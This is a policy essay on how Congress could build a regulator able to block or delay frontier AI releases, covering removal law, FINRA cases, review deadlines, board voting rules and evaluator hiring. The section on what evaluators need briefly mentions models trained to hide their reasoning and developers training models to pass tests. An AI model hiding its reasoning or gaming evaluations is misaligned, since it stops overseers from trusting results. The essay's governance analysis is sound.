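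The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct historical tradition, which a new AI commission would lack. In a separate ruling the same day, the court found that Trump had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before he fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

Chief Justice Roberts left one opening when he wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Congress could therefore probably set up an independent testing office that reported to it, much as GAO does. The office could examine models and publish its verdicts, but it could not block a release. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head of GAO may not carry out laws,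 because Congress can remove him. Only an agency under the president could enforce the office's findings, and the law could require that agency to explain publicly any decision to ignore them.

Congress can also make a commission harder for the president to control without protecting its members from being fired. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a bare majority of votes. On a commission of five with three members from the president's party, a rule that four must agree would let the other two block a decision by voting together. Such rules slow decisions, and a commission that loses members may be unable to act at all.

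A four-vote rule favours developers if the commission must vote to block a model, because it makes blocking harder. It favours caution if the commission must vote to approve a model. A president could also stop the commission from acting by firing two members and leaving their seats empty. Every model would then go on sale under a law that allows release unless the commission objects, and none would under a law that requires its consent.

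The court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency head appoints, and its ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. A chief scientist with the right to refuse a certificate, modeled on NASA's technical authority, might therefore be no safer from dismissal than a commissioner. The scientist's written refusal would be better protected if the law required the body to send it to Congress.

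### What the FINRA cases allow a private body to do

FINRA's opponents argue that if it is private, Congress has given a company government power without enough oversight. If it is really part of the government, they argue, nobody appointed its hearing officers in the way the Constitution requires (Quinn Emanuel, *FINRA Under Fire*). A private AI standards body would face the same arguments from the first developer it punished.

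In the leading case, FINRA ordered a broker called Alpine Securities to stop charging excessive fees, found that it had broken the order more than 35,000 times, and in 2023 moved to expel it through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel the firm this way until the SEC, the public agency that supervises FINRA, had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and FINRA then changed its rules to require the review.

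In April 2026 a district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she considered FINRA a private body and found its powers lawful because it is subordinate to the SEC, which must approve many of its actions before they take legal effect. She had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim that firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court.

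The jury question is the most dangerous for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC needed a jury trial to impose certain fines for fraud. In March 2026 another appeals court ruled on the case of a man whom FINRA had barred for life and ordered to repay investors more than $130,000. He lost because he had not first raised his constitutional arguments with the SEC, but the court added that he "may well have been entitled to a jury trial" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). One judge also questioned the old defence that brokers accept FINRA's procedures by joining it, because Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

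A private AI body could therefore probably write standards and test models, provided a public agency approved the standards and reviewed any serious sanction before it took effect. Its legal position would be weaker than FINRA's if it enforced limits written by Congress. The court in Alpine's 2024 case noted that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules, and hinted that enforcing federal law might be a bigger problem. It would be legally safer for an ordinary court to impose any fines.

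| Legal form | Who can dismiss its leaders | What it could do to a developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency under the president | The president, at any time | Write binding limits, test models and block a release | A new president, or a lobbied one, can change its decisions |
| Commission with protected members | The president, but only for a stated cause | Probably no more than test, publish and advise | Courts would probably strike down the protection if it issued orders |
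| Private body under a public agency | Its own board, unless the law says otherwise | Write standards and test; block a release once the agency has agreed | The supervising agency still answers to the president |

A private body gives less protection from the White House than its supporters hope, because its orders need the approval of an agency that the president controls. It does have the freedom to hire and pay people outside government rules, and it puts some distance between the scientists who test a model and the officials who could fire them. A public agency is the better choice for issuing the final order, because it can hold a dangerous model without waiting for another body's review.

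### What binds developers already

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

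The Commission can therefore stop a particular model because of its risks, whereas no American regulator has a law written for that purpose. But the AI Act does not specify the level of ability at which the Commission must act, and a developer does not need its approval before release. The Commission could in effect draw a red line by restricting one model and explaining why, since other developers would learn from the decision where the line was. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, protections that Anthropic did not have in June.

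American state laws mostly check whether a company follows a policy it wrote itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 also holds developers to their own policies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in its final form, but the version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a sort of red line, though a vague one, but the governor's amendments removed it.

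California's AB 1405 is about registering AI auditors. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but it need not define what the others should count as a failure. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have judged models against its own plan, which the attorney general had to accept first, so someone other than the developer would have had a say in how much risk was tolerable. Certification would have given developers more protection in some lawsuits, but it was optional, and they could have released models without it.

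### What the new Congress could pass

Only Congress can create a national body with the power to block a release. Except for Khanna's proposed ban and licensing agency, the bills it has considered would do less than that. Even the Great American AI Act would not require approval before release. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents that developers report to it. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

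Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) notes that Trump keeps his veto and has promised to use it, although he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, because several Republican senators already want action. He doubts that a strong bill could get the 67 needed to override a veto. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to secure their models against theft by China. He is also more hopeful about adding money for CAISI to spending bills that the president cannot easily reject. Congress could also question company staff under oath about models still in training. Wiblin openly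 campaigns for much stricter limits, which makes his pessimism about passing them soon more credible.

A binding federal limit therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or another incident changes enough votes. His position may be shifting slightly, since his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But De Mooy explains that the president cannot create new compulsory rules unless Congress has already granted him the power. Legislators who want a regulator could meanwhile build up the staff and tests that CAISSI would need under any of the proposals.

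### What an evaluator has to see

A body that cannot examine models can make little use of a power to block them. An evaluator needs the exact version the developer intends to release and a version without safeguards. Comparing the two shows how much protection depends on the safeguards. Access must also cover models that the company uses only internally, since the summer's break-ins happened before release.

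Training records can reveal things that tests cannot, such as whether a model has already seen the test answers, how much computing power the company used, and whether training taught the model to hide its reasoning. The evaluator also needs to know how the company connects its models to tools and to each other. De Mooy warns that reviewing one model at a time misses risks that arise when many agents share information and permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

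Most of this work can take place on the developer's own computers, so the body does not need to hold a copy of the weights that could be stolen. But the developer might watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. The law should therefore give the evaluator a sealed part of the system, with logs that the developer can inspect only after the test is retired.

In an essay published in September, Amodei proposed solving the access problem by embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Anthropic committed to this and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which led to the arrangement that began in November. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and notice problems that a visitor with a month's access would miss. But the companies admit these evaluators voluntarily, so they can end the arrangement.

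Governments can withdraw access too, as UK AISI found in September. Although it was the best-funded testing institute in the world, it had no legal right to access any model. It had tested OpenAI's Astra before release, but it did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

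The White House reversed its policy in October after British lobbying, and on the 12th the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

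A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a developer might then launch there late or not at all. An American body would have much more power, because the companies and most of their computers are within its jurisdiction. If a developer could not release a model until it had supplied everything on a published list, it would have good reason to do so quickly, and the body would not need to search its offices.

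The body also needs a legal right to publish. Without it, even evaluators with full access to models cannot warn anyone else if their superiors ignore them. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed his June executive order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed.

### One model from submission to order

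Suppose Congress has created such an agency and prohibited the public release of any model that can take over a simulated company network in at least half of its runs. The developer must show that its model is below the limit, so the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval has to be under 50%. The table gives an invented timetable for the review.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, a version without safeguards and the training records |
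| 3 | The agency confirms that nothing is missing, and a 30-day clock starts |
| 20 | The agency sends the developer its provisional finding and places a temporary hold on release |
| 27 | The developer's reply is due |
| 33 | The agency issues its decision, with written reasons |
| 47 | The deadline for a first court ruling, if the developer appeals on the day of the decision |

The agency has to announce when each review period starts, because otherwise a developer cannot tell when the agency is late. De Mooy points out that the start was undefined for GPT-5.6.

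In this example, the model succeeds in 18 of the first 40 runs, or 45%. The upper bound is a little over 60%, so the agency imposes a hold. The developer objects that a fault in the simulated network made several takeovers too easy. The fault is real, so the agency repairs the network and performs 60 new runs. The model succeeds in 33 of them, or 55%, and the upper bound rises to about 68%.

De Mooy would limit the agency to five possible decisions: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. In this case the agency chooses a limited release. The developer may supply the model to vetted security teams but may not sell it to the public. The order lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it, and the developer can submit an improved version at any time.

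If the developer appeals, the hold stays in place while the court considers the case. Judges can check whether the agency followed its published method, answered the developer's objections and had substantial evidence, though they are poorly placed to rescore a cyber test. They can read secret test material in a closed hearing. They should also be able to lift the hold if the agency cannot explain its decision, because otherwise an appeal would offer no protection.

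During the review, the agency could announce that it had placed a hold and for how long, but keep the technical finding confidential until its decision. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, two brokers claimed that business partners had cut them off within days after FINRA publicly accused them, before any hearing. A provisional finding that turned out to be wrong could harm an AI developer in the same way.

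### If the body misses its deadline

If the agency still had no decision on day 33, perhaps because it lacked staff or its members disagreed, the developer could release the model without penalty under OpenAI's proposal. Khanna's certificate would instead keep the model off the market until the agency decided.

The case for release is that a company should not suffer because a public body is slow. A rule that keeps models off the market until officials decide also lets them quietly punish a company by failing to decide. De Mooy, like OpenAI, would make release the default unless the government invokes a specific legal power. At present that power would probably be export control, which raised legal doubts in June, so her exception needs a better statute.

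Allowing release when a review runs late is risky because the most dangerous models probably take the longest to assess. Suppose the agency can review four models a month and developers submit six. If late models can be released, two a month reach the public unreviewed, and developers have a reason to submit models when the agency is busiest. If late models must wait, the queue grows by two a month and reaches 12 after six months, which is three months' work.

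The difference between the two rules matters more because Congress has to fund the agency every year. If it failed to, the agency's testers would stop work. The release rule would then suspend the limit without a vote to suspend it. The waiting rule would halt every frontier release in the country, so developers would quickly lobby Congress to fund the agency. That gives the waiting rule an advantage under a president or Congress that wanted the agency to fail.

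Neither rule has to apply to every model. The agency could run a short first round of tests within ten days of starting the clock. A model that was clearly below the limit could go on sale at the deadline even if the full review was unfinished. A model that exceeded the limit, or was too close to it to judge, would wait for one further fixed period, perhaps 30 days. After that, the agency would have to persuade a court to extend the hold. If the agency could not run the first tests, the model would wait for the same period. The clock would stop whenever the developer was late with its records, so that neither side could gain by stalling.

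## Choosing who sits on the body

The people who vote on whether an agency should hold back a model have to judge whether a test was sound, which takes technical knowledge, and how much risk hospitals and businesses should bear so that defenders can use the model.

### What each group knows and stands to gain

Most people who know enough to sit on such a board also have something to gain from its decisions.

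| Group | What it knows | What it stands to gain or protect |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How models learn and why a test might mislead | Grants, computing credits and future jobs, often from developers |
| Current company staff | Unreleased models and their safeguards | Salaries, shares and their employer's lead |
| Former company staff | Much of the same, until it goes out of date | Any shares they have kept; sometimes a grievance |
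| Biology, cyber and nuclear security specialists | What an attacker needs and which steps are hard | Money and attention for their field |
| Safety engineers from other industries | How complex systems fail and how managers miss warnings | Consulting work |
| Measurement scientists | How large a test's error is and whether it measures the right thing | Very little |
| Intelligence officials | What hostile states and criminals are trying to do | Powerful models for their own agencies |
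| Open-source developers | What people do with a model once its weights are public | Freedom to keep publishing weights |
| Civil society groups | Harms to people whom developers rarely meet | Donations and influence, which alarm can increase |
| Allied governments | Incidents and test results in their own countries | Early access to American models |
| The public | Which risks they are willing to live with | Useful products, and safety from harms they did not choose |

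No single group of experts knows enough to set the red lines alone. A machine-learning researcher can get a model to explain how to grow a virus but may not know which steps a beginner would fail at in the laboratory. A biologist knows that, but could mistake memorised test answers for real ability. The body also needs measurement scientists, who are easy to overlook because they are not experts in any of the dangers. If the body had to act on ten test runs, it would need someone to explain how little it can conclude from so few.

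Intelligence officials and allied governments should brief the board but not vote. Intelligence agencies want models that are good at breaking into computers, and a foreign representative would answer to voters in another country. American courts would also be unlikely to let that representative vote on a binding order. Independent testers sign contracts with the developers they assess, which makes them less natural members than they seem. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a California legislator who wrote two new laws on AI auditors called this a possible conflict of interest.

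Civil society groups have a weaker claim to a seat on this body than on a general AI regulator. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in a paper she co-wrote in September that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A body that sets only red lines would leave most of those harms to other agencies. But it would also judge safeguards, some of which restrict people's privacy, such as identity checks and monitoring of what users type. At least one member should know how to object to such safeguards on privacy grounds.

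### Whether experts may decide how much risk others bear

Suppose every expert agreed that a new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed 10,000 people, and a 90% chance of speeding up medical research enough to save 500. On these invented figures, releasing it would lead to 10 deaths and prevent 450 on average, so a board could reasonably approve it. But the people at risk from the attack may not be the people who need the medicine, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Many people also think that one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, and knowing more about AI would not resolve either objection.

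Somebody has to choose which harms a red line covers and how small the remaining chance of those harms must be. Company executives make much of that choice today. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to decide that.

There is a respectable case for giving the choice to independent experts. Similar choices have been left to appointed officials before. Congress told the Federal Reserve to aim for stable prices and high employment, and the Fed's own officials decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. The NRC's appointed commissioners chose the 0.1% in their safety goals. Values and measurements are also hard to separate. For example, a board that tests models on a network with no active defenders accepts that it will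 sometimes treat a harmless model as dangerous. Americans may also prefer this arrangement. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which they trusted independent experts on AI guardrails more than they trusted the federal government or industry, although people can trust experts to advise them without wanting experts to decide.

AI experts disagree so much that whoever appoints them largely determines the limits they set. Hinton and Bengio, for instance, see a threat to humanity's existence, while LeCun sees mainly engineering failures. A president who appointed only people who agreed with LeCun could get a loose limit without anyone falsifying a test result. AI researchers also tend to earn a good living from the technology, which may make its risks seem more worthwhile to them than to someone who gets little from it.

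If elected politicians make the decisions with expert advice, voters can at least punish them for bad ones. The public seems to want more caution than it is getting. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives a similar figure of four in five, with almost as much support among Republicans.

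These polls also count against relying on politicians, who have not passed a binding national limit despite such large majorities. The polls don't show what the limit should be, either. Someone who supports standards that slow AI down has not said how much delay would be too much, or how much safety it should bring. And people in other countries can't vote in American elections, though an escaped model or an engineered disease could harm them just as much.

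Congress might also refuse to name an acceptable risk, because choosing any number above zero means admitting that some people may die. It never named one for nuclear power. But it got around a similar problem when it had to close military bases, which few members wanted to do in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and once the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list.

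An AI board could propose an acceptable level of risk in the same way, with its reasons, and that level would take effect after a fixed period unless Congress rejected it. The experts would do the difficult drafting, and every member of Congress would have a chance to object. This is better than either the experts or Congress deciding alone. Its weaknesses are that the level would take effect even if Congress never voted on it, and that rejecting it would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

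### Asking a citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to have a more direct say. A citizens' assembly works somewhat like a large jury. Organisers draw members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and discuss the question over several meetings before recommending an answer. Landemore, who sat on the governance committee of France's assembly on assisted dying, told Democracy Technologies that it had 185 members and met nine times.

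In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-tier process. It would begin with the AI companies' own chatbots, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. The chatbots would ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it, which could produce a draft within months. People would then debate the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft.

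Landemore has some evidence that the cheapest tier can work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles Anthropic had written. This is modest evidence, because following public principles is much easier than agreeing on an acceptable chance of disaster. Landemore also concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. A summary written by those models could be biased towards their values. The results would not be legally binding either, and she compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and frequently violate.

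In September she gave the assembly a more ambitious job, as a witness that rival AI companies and governments could all believe if they agreed to slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others. Landemore and Tang think AI companies and governments are in the same position, because each would rather slow down together than race alone. Each would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down, and a witness they all believed. Evaluators could do the verifying, but developers engage them and write the thresholds, so a rival government has little reason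 to accept their verdict. The witness would be a global assembly independent of both companies and governments.

This depends on whether each government would stop racing if it were certain that its rival had stopped. If one would still rather win, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma instead, and that government would keep racing whatever the witness reported. The American and Chinese governments have given little sign that they want a shared slowdown. The assembly's members also couldn't see inside a data centre, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators the governments distrusted. It is also unclear whether Washington would believe that Chinese members were free to disagree with Beijing.

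Critics also object more generally to choosing people by lot. Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians* would replace elected legislatures altogether, and The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that this would take the democracy out of government. People who aren't drawn would have no vote and nobody they could dismiss. This objection is much weaker against an assembly that advises Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* would shift attention from temporary assemblies to lasting groups of citizens. An AI limit needs lasting defenders because the companies' lobbyists will still be at work after an assembly's members go home in a few months.

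How members are briefed is another weak point. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 people who would train for three months and then choose between sets of principles for AI models. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the Commerce Department's testing centre would probably help vet them. People who start with little knowledge of AI could easily adopt the outlook of whoever teaches them. It would be safer to have experts who disagree write separate briefings and question each other in front of the members.

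Lay people have set limits on a frightening technology before. In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board held hearings for months and recommended safeguards much like those scientists had already proposed, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

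Besides adding time, the board let residents who feared the research see people like themselves question the scientists, which expert advice alone could not have done. Observer also credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. They may have helped, though Harvard and MIT would have drawn those companies anyway. The closest lesson for AI comes from the board's authority. It reported to a city government that could turn its recommendations into law, and it considered only one laboratory, not a worldwide industry.

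An assembly would be far too slow to judge a model during a 30-day review, but it could do more good before any model arrived. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they acted legitimately. For red lines, it could say how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the burden of proof, and the board could send those answers to Congress with its own proposal. If the board wanted to allow more risk than the assembly considered acceptable, it would have to explain why in public.

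### How the EU and the UN chose their experts

The European Union's scientific panel shows how to keep company employees off an expert body without losing contact with industry. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms. Under rules adopted in March 2025, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

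Experts apply through an open call. The European Commission (2025) asked applicants to declare any interest, including those of close family members, that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, and to update the declaration whenever their circumstances changed. Members sit as individuals and cannot send a substitute. They may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations are public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

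The European Commission says most of the members work in academia and the others in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society, so presumably none currently works for an AI provider. It is unclear how many used to work for one, own shares in one or have held research grants from one, and a list of employers cannot show this. Finding out would mean reading all 60 declarations, and even those might omit an old job that the member no longer considered relevant.

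The panel cannot block a model, but it can send the AI Office a formal warning, which the AI Act calls a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its own powers to investigate. This gives the experts more influence than ordinary advisers have, because officials who ignored an alert would find it hard to claim later that they had not been warned. The members also held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss the year's loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

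Industry has seats on a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also come from academia and civil society (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules. A new American board could easily lose most of a year in the same way.

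The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the different job of giving every country a shared account of the evidence. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024. While they were still negotiating its form, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) described the problem as balancing rigour against legitimacy. Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call for nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. It is not established how many of the 40 have company ties.

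The nationality limit means that Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the panel's 40 seats between them, although their countries' companies train most frontier models. The limit is sensible for a panel whose reports need the trust of nearly 200 governments, but it would exclude too many qualified people from a body that has to decide within weeks whether a test result is sound. The panel has no power over developers, though Jefferson Public Radio reports that its head was one of more than 200 people who signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

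### What Meta's Oversight Board could and could not change

Meta has more experience than any other AI company of giving outsiders power over its decisions. In January 2021, its Oversight Board began ruling on whether Facebook and Instagram should restore or remove particular posts. The members are mostly lawyers, journalists and human-rights specialists. Meta has promised to obey their rulings on individual cases. It must respond to their broader recommendations but can reject them.

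Some Oversight Board members now offer the Board as a guide for overseeing AI. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on her experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, stress binding decisions, secure funding, control over membership and standards from outside the company.

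In its best-known case, in May 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol but found that Facebook had no rule allowing an indefinite suspension. The company then set a limit of two years. Outsiders with no engineering role had thus made the company state a rule and follow it. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* claims wider influence over Meta's policies and enforcement, but the Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term* summarises a study that called the result "a tremendous missed opportunity".

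In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme and relaxed rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. It did not consult its Oversight Board, and a co-chair said the changes came as a surprise. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 campaign groups and experts had called on the members to resign. The members stayed and promised to examine the effects of the new policies on their cases. Staying may have been more useful than resigning, but they could not reverse Meta's decision.

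The Board still depended on Meta's money in July 2026, when it published research on political censorship by ten AI models, and no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). Meta had created the Board's powers and could set their limits.

An AI board would have the same weakness if it could rule on individual models but developers set the thresholds. If the board blocked a model for exceeding a company's limit, the company could raise the limit. The statute should give the board control of both the tests and the thresholds. Meta's case also suggests that outsiders without a technical background can make a company explain itself, which is a good reason to include one or two as voting members.

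### Nine seats, three of them linked to companies

The voting rule can matter as much as the choice of members. Suppose three members of a nine-person board work for different frontier developers, all three vote to release the model under review, and nobody abstains. The table shows how many votes each side would need from the other six members.

| Who votes | Share of votes required | Outsiders needed to block a release | Outsiders needed to approve a release |
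|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Simple majority | 5 | 2 |
| All nine | Two-thirds | 6 | 3 |
| Eight, without the developer's own employee | Simple majority | 5 | 3 |
| Eight, without the developer's own employee | Two-thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Only the six outsiders | Simple majority | 4 | 4 |
| Only the six outsiders | Two-thirds | 4 | 4 |

With a third of the seats, the company members cannot win a vote alone. But if blocking a model takes a simple majority, they need only two outsiders to prevent it, and if it takes two-thirds, they need only one. A supermajority rule therefore adds caution only when the board is voting to approve a model.

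Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a case, has less effect than one might expect. When the developer's own employee steps aside, approving a release takes one more outsider's vote, but blocking it takes as many as before, because the required number of votes stays at five or six and no outsider replaces the employee. A simple majority vote can also now end in a four-four tie, in which case the default rule would decide.

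Suppose, for illustration, that the model is dangerous and each outsider independently has a 70% chance of voting to stop it. If all nine members vote, the board stops the model 42% of the time when blocking takes a simple majority, 12% when blocking takes two-thirds, and 74% when approval takes two-thirds. The six outsiders voting alone would also stop it 74% of the time, and nine outsiders deciding by simple majority would stop it about 90% of the time. Real members influence one another, so the actual odds would differ, but the rules would probably rank in much the same order.

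Company members might not vote as a bloc. OpenAI's staff gave their own model a Critical rating, and an employee of a rival might welcome a delay to a competitor's launch. If the two remaining company members voted to block, they would need only three of the six outsiders for a simple majority. Either way, a developer could fairly complain that people with a commercial interest had decided its case.

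Recusal also works poorly for the board's most important votes, which set thresholds. A threshold binds every developer, so all three company members have a stake and should stand aside. That leaves six people to make the rules, or fewer if any of their seats are empty. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has often had too many vacancies to operate. If an AI board had a quorum of six, the resignation of one outside member could leave it unable to set a limit.

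### Voting seats or advisory seats for company experts

A vote would give company experts a reason to take the work seriously, and developers might accept an unwelcome decision more readily if their colleagues had helped make it. But a voting member needs to read the whole file, which for an unreleased model includes the training records, the safeguards and the ways testers got around them. An OpenAI employee should not see all of that for an Anthropic model, and Anthropic would have good reason to withhold records if one could. Recusing the developer's own employee would still leave its competitors' employees reading the file.

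Advisory seats avoid this problem. The company under review can argue its case and correct mistakes. The board can also consult experts from every developer on general questions, such as whether a test is out of date, without showing them anyone's secrets. Companies that want to vote on shared practices can do so elsewhere. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

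An adviser can have more influence than a voting member if nobody else present understands the subject. The board should therefore take company advice in writing, let other experts respond, and publish the exchange once it is safe. The company advisers should leave before the members deliberate. Some of the best people may decline a role with no vote, but they could join the board after leaving their companies if they met its rules on shares and waiting periods.

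A workable board might have nine full-time members: two machine-learning researchers, at least one of whom has worked at a frontier developer; a specialist in cyberattacks; a specialist in biological weapons; a safety engineer; a measurement scientist; someone who has built open models; and two members from outside the field, one with experience of civil liberties. A nuclear security specialist could advise when needed. Full-time service would matter because developers release new frontier models every few weeks. At the privacy board, only the chair is full-time, and only one of its 25 staff was a technologist at the end of 2023.

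For the members to issue binding orders, the president would have to nominate them and the Senate confirm them. Congress could write the qualification for each of the nine seats into the statute and allow no more than five members from one party, similar to the party limit it set for the NRC. It should not copy FINRA, whose board picks its own public members. A president could still choose nine qualified people who all thought the danger was exaggerated. At the confirmation hearings, senators could ask each nominee which existing models they would have blocked and why.

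## Recruiting and paying the technical staff

The nine board members would spend much of their time reading other people's test results, so the body's verdicts would depend on its staff, who need very different skills. Fewer of them need to have worked at a frontier developer than one might expect.

| Job | Main work | Need for experience inside a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Build tests, connect models to tools and draw out the most a model can do | Essential for the senior ones |
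| Specialists in cyberattack, biology and other dangers | Judge whether a model's help would matter to a real attacker | None |
| Statisticians | Work out how many runs a verdict needs and how large its error is | None |
| Security staff | Protect unreleased models and secret tests from theft | Useful, because they must work with the developers' systems |
| Lawyers | Draft orders and defend them in court | None |
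| Inspectors | Work inside developers and check records, monitoring and internal use of models | Essential for at least one person in each team |

The senior engineers need this experience to recognise when a low score comes from poor software tools rather than a weak model. Inspectors need it because someone who has never seen a training run may not know which logs to ask for. A team of three testing for one kind of danger could consist of an experienced engineer, a specialist in that danger and a statistician. Only a third of the evaluators would then need to come from the companies.

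### How UK AISI hired from the companies

Three public bodies already employ people to do some of this work. UK AISI has the most technical staff, and only the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Probably under 70 | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
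| Pay for technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | Mostly below $200,000 | Roughly €4,000 to €9,000 a month on the contracts offered to specialists |
| Turnover | No public rate; several senior scientists have left | No public rate; two directors left in four months | No public rate |

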